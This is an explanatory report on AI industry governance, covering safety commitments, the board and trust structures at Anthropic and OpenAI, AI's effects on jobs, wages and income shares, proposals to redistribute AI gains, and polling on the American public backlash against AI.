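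Safety measures spread most easily between companies when they cost little. Anthropic's current policy promises a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard, provided that the safeguard costs Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. Even then, Anthropic does not promise to delay a model. A pause is the most expensive precaution, and no company has led the others to pause by example. Karnofsky thinks that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a leader can get rivals to adopt cheap measures by example but needs governments or joint agreements for expensive ones.

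Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite of its commitments as an excuse to loosen their own without adopting its risk reports. They add that if the real obstacle is a collective action problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had spent years stalling regulation and that the race is therefore "their fault".

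### Boards, trusts and foundations

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual legal structures meant to keep investors from overriding safety. Public benefit status is the weakest part of these structures. It lets directors put the mission ahead of profit and protects them if shareholders complain, but it hardly forces them to do so. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, which leaves out people harmed by the company's product.

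Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the board, has more power. Anthropic has also given it a larger role in safety policy. If Anthropic justifies a risky model partly by citing the risk that rivals already create, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Since April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. In ordinary cases, though, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide, and the trust learns of the decision afterwards.

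At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The *AI Safety Index* urged OpenAI to end the leadership's power to override the group. The OpenAI Foundation sits above the leadership and appoints the company's directors. In 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and that a committee of the foundation can halt a release. On paper, this is stronger than public benefit status alone. But the boards of the foundation and the company had nearly the same members at the time of the reorganization, and the foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's share price.

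OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. It did not cite a particular dispute over safety. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote, but the directors gave way because they could not run the company without its employees.

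Anthropic's structure has held up better against outside pressure, since the company was able to refuse the Pentagon and accept the loss, but it did not preserve the pledge to pause. Under the company's rules, the board had to approve the February 2026 rewrite after consulting the trust. Few boards in the industry are better protected from their shareholders, but shareholders did not need to force the change. Anthropic's leaders had already concluded that falling behind would itself be bad for safety, and a trust can overrule that judgment only if its members disagree with it.

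## Who gains and who loses income from AI

Frontier developers earn much of their revenue from businesses, many of which buy AI to do the same work with less labor. The money these businesses save on wages may go to their owners, their customers, or the AI developers and their suppliers.

### From wages to shareholders

Suppose a company that processes insurance claims takes in $10 million a year, pays $6 million of it in wages and leaves $4 million for its owners. Its labor share, the part of its income that goes to workers, is 60%. It then buys an AI service for $500,000 a year and uses it to replace a third of its staff. This example leaves out other costs.

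| | Before AI | With AI, same prices | With AI, after rivals cut prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | $10 million | $10 million | $8.5 million |
| Workers get | $6 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| AI developer gets | nothing | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Owners get | $4 million | $5.5 million | $4 million |
| Labor share | 60% | 40% | 47% |

At first the company charges the same prices as before. Workers lose $2 million, the AI developer gets $500,000 and the company's owners gain $1.5 million. Some of the dismissed workers will find new jobs. But if many companies replace workers with AI at once, those workers will compete for the remaining jobs, which holds down pay for everyone with similar skills.

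The developer passes much of its $500,000 on to a few cloud providers, which buy chips from Nvidia. Law firms and software companies pay the same suppliers as the claims processor does, so part of the savings in every industry goes to a handful of companies.

Share ownership determines which people receive the profits. The richest tenth of American households own about 87% of household-owned stock, and the poorer half own about 1%. If ownership of the claims company follows the same pattern, about $1.3 million of the extra $1.5 million goes to the richest tenth and about $16,500 to the poorer half.

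An economy's labor share equals average hourly pay divided by the value of output per hour. It falls whenever output per hour grows faster than pay, even if nobody takes a pay cut. If output per hour rises by 3% and pay by 1%, a labor share of 60% drops to 58.8%.

### How the gains could spread

The last column of the table shows the result if rival claims processors buy the same AI and cut their prices. The owners' income returns to its original level, and customers save $1.5 million. Competition similarly limits how much of the gain AI developers can keep, through open-weight models and rapidly falling prices. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and any value they get from the service does not appear in income statistics.

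Lower prices can also create work. A translator who becomes twice as productive can charge half as much per page. The trade then needs 50% more translators if customers order three times as many pages, but a quarter fewer if they order only one and a half times as many. When productivity rises by a factor of *A* and prices fall in proportion, employment changes by a factor of *A*^(*η* − 1), where *η* is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. Employment grows if *η* is above 1.

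AI may help less skilled workers more than experts, because it gives a beginner advice that an expert doesn't need. This would narrow pay gaps among people who have jobs. But an employer whose beginners get more done may hire fewer of them.

*Workforce in motion*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the United States could gain more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But the new jobs would often suit different people. More than 70% of the decline in employment could be among the lowest-paid 40% of the workforce, while about 60% of the growth could be among the highest-paid 40%. Around 11 million workers may have to change occupation (the forecast range is 6 million to 16 million), and only one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining.

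### Young workers in payroll data

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranks occupations by how much of their work a language model could do and divides them into five groups.

The study found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).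 Older workers had no comparable gap.

Young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers in these jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did those in other jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and young workers' employment did not fall in the same way where people use it mainly to assist their own work.

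Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal, and they tested several other explanations. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, but adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates hardly changed the results. Leaving out technology firms also made little difference.

Education mattered much more. Before adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut this to 9 points. In another version of the sample, the same adjustment cut the fall from 19 points to 6, which was not statistically significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be especially good at replacing the knowledge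 that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

Jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, so some decline afterwards was likely. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since dropped by about 30. The end of the boom can explain the first 13 points of that drop, but it doesn't obviously explain the other 17.

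The size of the effect nationwide is uncertain because ADP's customers are not typical employers. From 2022 to 2024, the employment gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI grew by about 13 points in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, where both showed a gap of more than 20 points. The evidence that young people's office jobs declined is therefore fairly strong, but how much of the decline AI caused remains uncertain.

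*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, measures AI exposure by college major. It reports that employment among the most exposed new graduates fell by 5 percentage points at first, and their earnings by 13%. Earnings fell partly because some graduates took jobs in lower-paying industries.

### White-collar jobs below the trend

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute and the nonprofit RAISE US, covers white-collar workers of all ages. It estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people "not being hired in the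 first place", which fits the payroll data.

Comparing employment with its earlier trend supports much weaker conclusions about AI than comparing occupations does. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with 33.4 million if the earlier trend had continued. If employment was on trend at the end of 2019, a slowdown of only about two-thirds of a percentage point in annual growth would account for the whole shortfall. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. They also found that the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

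RAISE US has an interest in the subject. It has more than $500 million to spend on training and similar programs, and its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). These partners profit from AI but could also benefit from a finding that workers need the kind of help RAISE US offers.

### Studies that find little effect on jobs

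*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, found no detectable effect of AI on employment. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Claude to identify the most exposed ones. They measured how pay and employment changed in the most exposed occupations after 2023 and subtracted the change in the others. This isolates the effect of AI only if both groups would have changed in the same way without it.

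One study found no job losses from AI but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in exposed occupations. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no significant effect on top earners. The study estimated the lost pay at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. If this is right, AI is widening inequality without eliminating jobs. But low-paid workers got unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and those raises would probably have shrunk even without AI.

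The Apollo result is compatible with the payroll data on employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a study of whole occupations could easily miss their losses. The two studies disagree about pay, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed workers, though their data exclude bonuses and overtime.

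Others accept that young workers are struggling but doubt that AI is the main reason. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call that diagnosis flawed and have pointed to interest rates. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that the link with AI became much weaker once they accounted for remote work, which may make beginners harder to train. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the payroll data, exposure to AI still predicted a decline. The two studies therefore seem to disagree because they use different data. Neither can completely separate the effects of AI from those of remote work, since many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI.

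### Labor's share of income

In the second quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.8% of the value of output, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate quoted by Popular Information, a political newsletter. This was down from 63.9% in early 2000 and was the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

AI cannot have caused most of that fall. Labor's share has averaged 55.6% this decade (Fortune, 2026), and roughly three-quarters of the drop had already happened by the time the share reached that level. *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (Jayakumar, 2026) quotes the economist Loukas Karabarbounis, who found that labor's share as of 2022 was at its lowest since the Great Depression. ChatGPT came out only in November of that year.

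The labor share has continued to fall. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 1.6% lower than a year before, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Pay per hour therefore grew about 1.6 percentage points more slowly than the value of what workers produced per hour. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job site, reported that output rose 1.7% in the second quarter while hours worked rose only 0.3%. It listed AI as one possible reason, along with other gains in efficiency and a better allocation of workers.

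### Who owns the shares

In the third quarter of 2025, the richest 1% of households held $28.3 trillion in stocks and mutual funds, about half of the total held by all households (FRED, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, 2026). The next 9% held another $20.9 trillion (FRED, *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th*, 2026). The poorer half of households held 1.1% of the total in early 2026 (FRED, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026). These figures leave out most workplace pension plans, so they somewhat understate how many people gain when share prices rise.

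Household stock wealth grew by $10.31 trillion in 2025, to $67.77 trillion, in what Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) called an "AI-driven rally". The Federal Reserve's household accounts don't separate AI companies from others, and any such split would depend on how much of Amazon or Microsoft counts as AI. If AI accounted for half of the growth, and the gains followed stock ownership, the richest tenth gained about $4.5 trillion from it and the poorer half about $57 billion. The bottom 90% of households own about 13% of the stocks, so Axios exaggerated when it wrote that 90% of the population hadn't benefited from the boom. On average, though, each of those households gained far less than one in the richest tenth.

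The largest gains per person went to insiders. About 600 OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, an average of $11 million per employee, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*. Ordinary savers could not buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market until November 2026, when the company was already worth about $1.5 trillion.

### Proposals to share the gains

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned of a future of "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". He wants the government to track job losses better and give employers tax incentives to keep their staff. He also supports wage insurance, which pays people the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, he thinks a universal basic income may be necessary, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains, which he would help pay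 as Anthropic's chief executive. He also suggested universal capital accounts, which give everyone some investments of their own.

Most such proposals would divide the proceeds of AI but would do little to change how much a developer gains by moving fast. The table includes some ideas that are not Amodei's.

| Proposal | Who gains | Effect on the reward for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher tax on AI companies' profits | Recipients of public spending | Little, since fast and slow developers lose the same share |
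| Extra tax on very large profits | Recipients of public spending | Lower, since winning the race pays less |
| Higher capital gains tax | Recipients of public spending | Slightly lower for founders and staff |
| Tax on automation | Recipients of public spending, and workers who keep their jobs | Lower, since AI that replaces workers saves customers less |
| Public ownership stakes | Taxpayers | None, unless the government uses its votes |
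| Capital accounts | Everyone who gets an account | None |
| Wage insurance | Workers who move to lower-paid jobs | None directly |
| Tax incentives to keep staff | Employers and their staff | Slightly lower, for the same reason as a tax on automation |

In the two-company game, an ordinary profit tax does little to encourage caution. Against a cautious rival, a 40% tax reduces a company's expected payoff from 60.2 to 36.1 if it goes fast and from 48 to 28.8 if it is cautious, so going fast is still better. A windfall pledge of the same size works better because the money goes to the loser, which makes losing less costly. The tax does strengthen liability if companies cannot deduct damages from their taxes. It then lowers the extra cost that a catastrophe must carry to make both companies choose caution from 122 to 73.

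An extra tax on very large profits would weaken the contest between AI companies, because it would reduce the extra profit from winning but not the profit that every surviving company keeps whether or not it wins. To work, the tax would have to be hard to avoid, and it would not affect developers abroad.

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines, along with a 32-hour week at the same pay. Such a tax would reduce how much a business saves by automating, and so how much it would pay for AI. But the IRS would have to decide which machine replaced which worker, and the tax could discourage uses of AI that make goods cheaper. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced a more modest bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. It would improve the evidence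 on job losses but would not transfer any money.

Public ownership has a recent precedent in the chip industry. In August 2025 the federal government took a stake of nearly 10% in Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. A similar stake in an AI developer would give taxpayers part of the profits, but the government would then have a reason to want the developer to grow quickly while it may also have to decide whether a model is safe to release.

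A 2025 tax law has already created a small kind of capital account, in which American children born from 2025 through 2028 can each receive $1,000 invested in American shares. At about 3.6 million births a year, that costs about $3.6 billion annually. By comparison, moving 1% of the stocks households own to the poorer half of the country would take more than $500 billion.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would rather preserve work than compensate people for losing it. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that workers get better pay and conditions when employers have to compete for them, which a cash payment alone doesn't achieve.

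Wage insurance would be cheaper than a basic income because it covers only people who lose pay. If all 11 million workers in McKinsey's estimate changed occupation and earned $10,000 a year less, replacing all their lost pay would cost $110 billion a year. Wage insurance might also make AI easier to sell, since insured workers have less reason to resist it.

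## What critics of AI companies object to

Some critics of AI companies object that too much of the money goes to too few people. Wage insurance, like most proposals to share the proceeds of AI, addresses only this complaint. Many critics would still object if everyone got a fair share. Some say that nobody asked them whether they wanted the technology, some think it damages things that money can't replace, and some don't trust the people in charge. Politicians often make all four complaints in one speech, but a policy that addresses one may not address the others.

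### Money, consent, meaning and trust

The economic objection to AI applies even if AI works and stays under control. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick argues that AI can do great damage just by strengthening the existing trend toward concentration of capital. He expects this even if AI makes people better off in general. Butterick is not neutral, since he represents people who are suing AI companies. But pointing to better or cheaper products doesn't answer his argument, because he grants that the products may be good.

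Some people in the industry share part of this worry. When a journalist asked Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whether AI would create a permanent underclass, he replied that it was "basically a societal choice" (quoted in the blog New Savanna, 2026). Clark expected a bad outcome if society let the technology develop first and considered the effects later, but he thought careful developers and policymakers could prevent it. New Savanna expresses little faith in either group.

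Critics object that a few companies are changing how everyone lives and works without their consent. *Artificial Power*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns that accepting the industry's course as inevitable leads to a future that "disenfranchises large sections of the public", whether or not the technology works. On a smaller scale, Butterick learned in 2022 that AI companies had trained models on his work without asking him. A payment would give him a share of the gains, but the companies would still have used his work without his consent.

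People who worry about children, art, faith, meaningful work or human contact may accept that a machine does a task well and still want a person to do it. Even if a chatbot could write a better sermon, a congregation comes to hear its pastor. Pope Leo XIV, the first pope from the United States, told his cardinals in May 2025 that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labor. He had chosen his name partly in honor of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution. Americans seem to draw a similar line between tasks. *Americans want AI to stay out of their personal lives*, by Terrence O'Brien, describes a Pew Research Center survey in which they didn't mind AI predicting the weather but didn't want religious or dating advice from it.

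The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) makes the case for distrust by comparing what AI companies say with what they do. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund and a stronger safety net. But its president, Greg Brockman, had given millions to a super PAC that opposes state regulation of AI. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.) OpenAI was also supporting an Illinois bill, opposed by Anthropic, that would shield it from liability for large-scale harm. This record doesn't prove bad faith, since a company can sincerely want a wealth fund and still dislike state regulation. But a promise to share profits or protect children won't reassure people who expect the company to break it, so distrust makes the other complaints harder to settle.

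### Critics on the left and the right

Senator Bernie Sanders objects mainly to how the gains from AI would be divided. In October 2025, his staff on the Senate labor committee estimated that AI and other automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The estimate is weakly supported because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines could take over. Sanders argues more broadly that a few billionaires will decide how the country uses AI and keep most of the benefit. He often uses AI executives' own statements to make his case. The journalist Jasmine Sun notes in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) that such statements make up most of one of his most popular videos.

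Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York has warned that the public could also pay if the industry fails. At a House hearing in November 2025, she described the AI boom as a possible bubble and said the government should not bail the companies out. She also sponsors a bill that would let people sue over realistic but fake sexually explicit images of them (deepfakes) made without their consent.

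Unions want a share of the money and a say in how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, want laws requiring a human driver in self-driving trucks.

On the right, Senator Josh Hawley stresses work and family. In a September 2025 speech, he called the industry's ambitions transhumanist, meaning they aim to overcome the limits of human nature, and said they were incompatible with American ideals. He has sponsored bills to ban AI companions for children and to let people sue companies that train models on their work or personal data without consent.

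Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, has complained that a nail salon in Washington faces more rules than an AI company. He and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

Not all religious conservatives want to slow AI down. In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump in support of fast progress on tools that could, for example, cure diseases, but they objected to autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control.

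Conservatives and progressives cooperate most easily on local, practical questions. In Hendersonville, North Carolina, a lifelong conservative and his progressive neighbor campaign together against AI-powered cameras that read license plates, according to The McDowell News' *Big Tech facing a bipartisan backlash in US* (2026). The largest network has 120,000 cameras, and authorities can search its records without a warrant. About 100 jurisdictions paused or canceled their contracts with the company that runs it in 2026, though the company says far more are joining than leaving.

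The critics differ more in their remedies than in their complaints. Sanders's robot tax and shorter working week would give the government and unions a larger role. Hawley's bills would mostly create prohibitions and rights to sue, without redistributing income. The two approaches overlap, since Hawley now supports a national moratorium on data centers and Bannon has called for higher taxes on the rich.

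Voters may be less divided on remedies than these politicians are. In a July 2026 survey, 69% supported forcing AI companies to put half of their stock into a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*), which is more than Democrats alone could account for. But *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) describes the respondents as employees, so the result may not hold for the whole population. Support for a proposal also often falls once people hear the case against it, so the survey in CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) gave respondents arguments on both sides of 79 proposals. It found growing anxiety about losing work but no consensus on what to do about it.

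Both parties' voters also trust the government more when their own side runs it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 54% in 2024. Among Republicans, the figure fell from 70% to 61%. Sanders's program needs a capable and trustworthy government, but the voters most likely to want the program have lost confidence in that government.

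### AI populism and the charge of oligarchy

According to Sun, AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires are pushing AI on the public to lay people off and surveil them. They don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless cars are safer, because they reject the change in society that these products represent.

Her account also explains why the backlash can look incoherent to people in the industry. Her friends in AI tell her that blocking data centers will only move construction abroad. She thinks they are probably right but are missing the point. Most people know nobody at an AI company and have no way to influence what it builds, so they use whatever leverage they can find. Politicians and interest groups attach AI to policies they already wanted, with Sanders treating it as a new reason to tax billionaires and the Pentagon as a reason to seek control over private companies.

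Sun explains such resistance using the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey's distinction between technologies that enable people to do new things and technologies that replace people. Astronomers welcomed the telescope because it let them see the moons of Jupiter and put few people out of work, while hand-loom weavers fought the power loom because it did their work. Sun concludes that only a large political bargain that redistributes the gains and addresses the public's main fears could end the conflict peacefully, though she admits she doesn't know what it would contain.

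The journalist Brian Merchant thinks the term "AI populism" is unnecessary. In a passage quoted by Precariat Musings' *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* (2026), he argues that it is really just populism, and that most people see AI as an extension of an economy that was already unfair. If he is right, a government could win people over to AI by making the economy fairer, without changing the technology. Sun's view implies that people might still resist AI even then, because it is the part of the elite's plans that they can see and sometimes stop.

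David Wallace-Wells, a New York Times columnist, is more concerned with power than with income. In a May 2026 essay excerpted in New Savanna's *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026), he wrote that the biggest AI companies now look to many people like "the new faces of American oligarchy". He describes five companies, run by five men whom many readers could name, that are asking Americans to let them remake the economy and even how people think, while admitting that they don't fully understand how their models work. He adds that the country spent more on AI infrastructure in 2025 than on single-family homes, although a housing shortage is a large part of its cost-of-living crisis.

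A wealth fund would not fully answer this argument, because the same five men would still make the decisions. The voting structures of SpaceX and Anthropic, which leave control with their founders, support the argument. But Wallace-Wells also describes a future in which AI spreads slowly through many businesses and much of the power ends up outside the leading companies. Cheap open-weight models make that future more likely.

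### What pollsters asked and when

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five AI polls that recruited people at random, leaving out panels that anyone can join. All five found more negative than positive views. The table includes three of these polls, plus a March poll of registered voters by NBC News (2026) and a Gallup survey of Generation Z.

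| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, February 24 to March 4 | 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 | Whether AI makes them feel excited, hopeful or angry | 22% excited, 18% hopeful, 31% angry |
| NBC News, February 27 to March 3 | 1,000 registered voters | Whether "the benefits outweigh the risks of AI" or the reverse | 57% risks, 34% benefits |
| Quinnipiac, March 19 to 23 | 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% harm, 34% good |
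| Pew, June 22 to 28 | 3,488 adults | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% equally |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October 9 to 13 | 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |

The wording of poll questions affects the results. Pew offers a middle answer, which more than a third of people choose. When NBC News asked voters to rate their feelings about AI, 26% were positive and 46% negative. Of the 14 people, groups and subjects that voters rated, only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse net ratings than AI.

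Concern about AI came before the political backlash. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, it kept rising only among adults under 30, from 42% to 55%, and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The mix of people who were concerned therefore changed after 2023, and how much it mattered to them probably changed too.

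Newer surveys suggest that opinion has worsened on specific subjects. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults conducted from October 12 to 18. More respondents than before worried that AI was moving too fast, and the share who expected it to harm the environment and schools rose sharply, mainly because of young adults. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers.

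Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Generation Z who felt excited about AI fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt angry about it rose from 22% to 31%, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, thinks worse prospects for entry-level workers may explain the anger, which would fit the payroll data on young people in jobs exposed to AI. In the same survey, 74% of schoolchildren and 83% of Generation Z adults thought AI designed to complete tasks faster was likely to make learning harder, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026).

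From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but by June 2025 the two parties were level at about 50%. A year later, Democrats were ahead, at 56% to 49%. The gap was wider in a September 2026 poll that asked about danger, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov uses the kind of panel that Roser left out.

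### Does inequality drive the hostility?

In *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La*, published on the news site Talking Points Memo soon after the federal government shutdown of late 2025, the site's founder, Josh Marshall, wondered whether opposition to AI had become inseparable from the debate over inequality. He suspected that AI had become a symbol of a society in which a few technology billionaires make all the big decisions. But he warned that even if it makes logical sense to connect AI with inequality, that connection may have little to do with why the public dislikes AI.

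The October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos allows a partial test, because respondents rated several dangers separately. The table shows how many people called each danger a high risk, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

| Danger | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
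| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Most people worry about inequality, but it ranks fourth of these five and divides the parties far more than the first three. Two-thirds of Democrats see a high risk of greater inequality, compared with 36% of Republicans, but 47% of Republicans say AI is bad for society. So at least 11% of Republicans, or nearly a quarter of the party's critics, think AI is bad for society but don't see a high risk of greater inequality. The true share is probably larger, since some Republicans who worry about inequality may still think AI is good overall.

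Polls give mixed evidence on whether attitudes toward AI vary with income and class. ABC News found that similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk of more inequality, so the worry is not confined to people who expect to lose from AI. But in the NBC News poll, voters who called themselves upper class had slightly more positive than negative feelings about AI, while voters overall were negative by 20 points. *Poll* (Smith, 2026) quotes the pollster Micah Roberts, who found that hostility fell as education rose. These differences may reflect who gains and who loses from AI, but familiarity may also play a part, since 77% of professionals and managers had recently used AI, compared with 50% of blue-collar workers.

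Age divides people more than class does. Voters aged 18 to 34 viewed AI negatively by a net 44 points, while men over 50 viewed it positively by 2. Young people have more working years at stake and own fewer shares, which fits an economic explanation. That explanation doesn't fit retired people well. They have no jobs to lose, yet in Pew's June survey 59% of those 65 and older were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest share of any age group.

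A general sense that the system is unfair also does not explain the jump in concern about AI. In the NBC News poll, 59% agreed that the country's economic and political systems were "stacked against people like me", barely more than the 57% who agreed in September 2022. That sense may still have made people more willing to believe the worst about a new technology that billionaires control.

Inequality therefore seems to be one of several causes of the backlash, and a stronger one among Democrats. Fear of losing a job is more widespread, and it is also a worry about income, even for people who never mention inequality. Sanders can address both concerns by talking about layoffs. Researchers could test this better by asking the same people about inequality, jobs, trust and AI, then comparing those of the same party, age and education.

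International comparisons suggest that government institutions affect how people view AI. Worldwide, 59% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to do more good than harm, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). The columnist Michelle Goldberg, quoted in Precariat Musings, suggests that Americans dislike AI more than others do because they know their government is too slow to handle it. Countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence of this.

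### How the industry explains its unpopularity

Some executives have been slow to notice AI's poor polling. When Axios told Rahul Vohra, whose company makes an AI email assistant, about the polls, he replied, "We don't really see that." Executives who have noticed often blame warnings of disaster. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that respected people had done a lot of damage by spreading a "doomer" story about AI. Trump has called the warnings a hoax.

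The timing gives this explanation some support. Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, while AI researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, were warning publicly that AI might cause human extinction. But ChatGPT had also just come out, so people were reacting to what they could now see as well. Roser notes that 73% of respondents in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Only 33% in the ABC News poll see a high risk of extinction, which suggests that this fear is widespread but mild for most people.

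Warnings about jobs may have mattered more. Amodei gave the best-known one in May 2025, when he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. But in 2024, 64% of Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. By June 2026 the share was 71%, so his warning and everything else in between added only seven points. Silence is not an obvious alternative either. *America Isn’t Ready for What AI Will Do* (2026) describes how chief executives talked openly about AI and jobs in early 2025 and then all stopped at about the same time, and it presents the silence as more worrying than what they had said.

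The effect of negative news coverage is harder to determine. A good test would compare people who follow AI news closely with otherwise similar people who don't. Journalists did not invent the most alarming statements, though. The New Republic points out that executives spent years alternating between visions of extinction and mass unemployment, which may have impressed investors but ignored most people's everyday worries.

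The industry's second reply is that people value the tools they use, and polls largely support this. In Pew's February survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots. About 61% of those users said chatbots helped their productivity, and about 10% said they hurt it. In the ABC News poll, more Americans said AI was good for them personally (50%) than said it was good for society (42%).

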